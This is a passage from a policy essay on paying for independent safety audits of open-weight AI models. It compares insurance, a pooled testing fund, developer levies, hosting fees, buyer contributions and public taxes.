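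Weil would have insurers reassess a developer that moves from a closed model to an open-weight release. That could pay for a serious test when it is most useful. However, insurers normally limit risk by requiring clients to fix problems during the policy, and a developer can't fix copies of its weights that other people hold. Courts may also struggle to decide whether the developer is liable for harm done with a copy someone else altered. An insurer might respond by charging so much that the developer keeps the model closed. Weil would accept that outcome if the price reflected the real risk, but an insurer with little data could easily set it too high.

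Insurers also have little reason to test for the worst disasters. Weil acknowledges that such losses would exceed what any insurer could pay, so the insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor. Weil wants separate public oversight of those risks.

### Using a fund to test open-weight models

A pooled fund could pay for tests of released open-weight models even if their developers refused to join. It could have hired a team to test Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, for example, without a contract with Moonshot or Z.ai.

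But developers outside the scheme would get their models tested without paying. If the members were mainly large American companies, they would be paying to test free Chinese models that compete with their own. They might object to the expense, or they might press the fund to look for faults in their rivals' models. The members should therefore have no say in which models the fund tests. A few funders already pay for much of the outside testing, and a single fund could leave the choice of models in even fewer hands.

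The fund would also have to decide what counts as one model. Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to apply only to a particular version in a particular use. That rule suits a company's chatbot, but applying it strictly to open weights could require a new audit for every host's filters and every altered copy, which no fund could afford. A more practical fund would test the original weights, including by adversarial fine-tuning, and leave businesses to pay for tests of their own products.

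### Levies, hosting fees and taxes

Kalkar and colleagues argue that the companies that create a risk should pay to check it, because they know more about it than outsiders and profit from the product. The argument is weaker for an open-weight developer that gives its model away, because other companies may earn more by hosting it or building products on it, and they also benefit from an audit.

| Source of money | Who would pay | Main advantage for open-weight models | Main gap |
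|---|---|---|---|
| Levy on developers | Mostly large AI companies | Large, steady income from few payers | Foreign developers may not pay, and small ones pay little |
| Hosting fee | Companies that sell access to the model | Raises money from foreign models hosted locally | Misses people who run their own copies |
| Contributions from buyers | Businesses and governments that use the model | Payers want to know about faults | Each may wait for others to pay |
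| Taxes | The public | Can cover models that earn no money | Politicians influence the budget and targets |

A hosting fee would raise the most from the most widely used models, which existing government tests don't always cover. If hosts paid 1% of their income from each open-weight model, a model would need to earn them $30 million to fund a $300,000 audit. At Kimi K3's listed prices, that is about 5.6 trillion tokens, assuming four input tokens for every output token. Popular models might earn that much, but many others would not, so the fees would need to go into a common pool. Hosts would probably pass the cost on to customers, and a high fee would encourage large customers to run the model themselves.

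Buyers could share the cost of testing models, as cloud companies already do for software audits through Alpha-Omega. A government could also require an independent test before it buys a service built on a model. But buyers will mainly want to know whether a model is safe for them to use, so they have less reason to pay for a test of whether a criminal could retrain it to help build a weapon.

The strongest case for using taxes is that the people at risk may never use the model. An article in Tech Policy Press recommends combining government and charitable money for independent tests, possibly by redirecting existing technology subsidies. The UK AI Security Institute shows that a government can sustain work on this scale. Brundage and colleagues put its annual funding at £66 million, perhaps a quarter of what the levy would raise from $700 billion of capital spending. But the institute's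 budget pays for much more than tests of open-weight models, and a later government could cut it.
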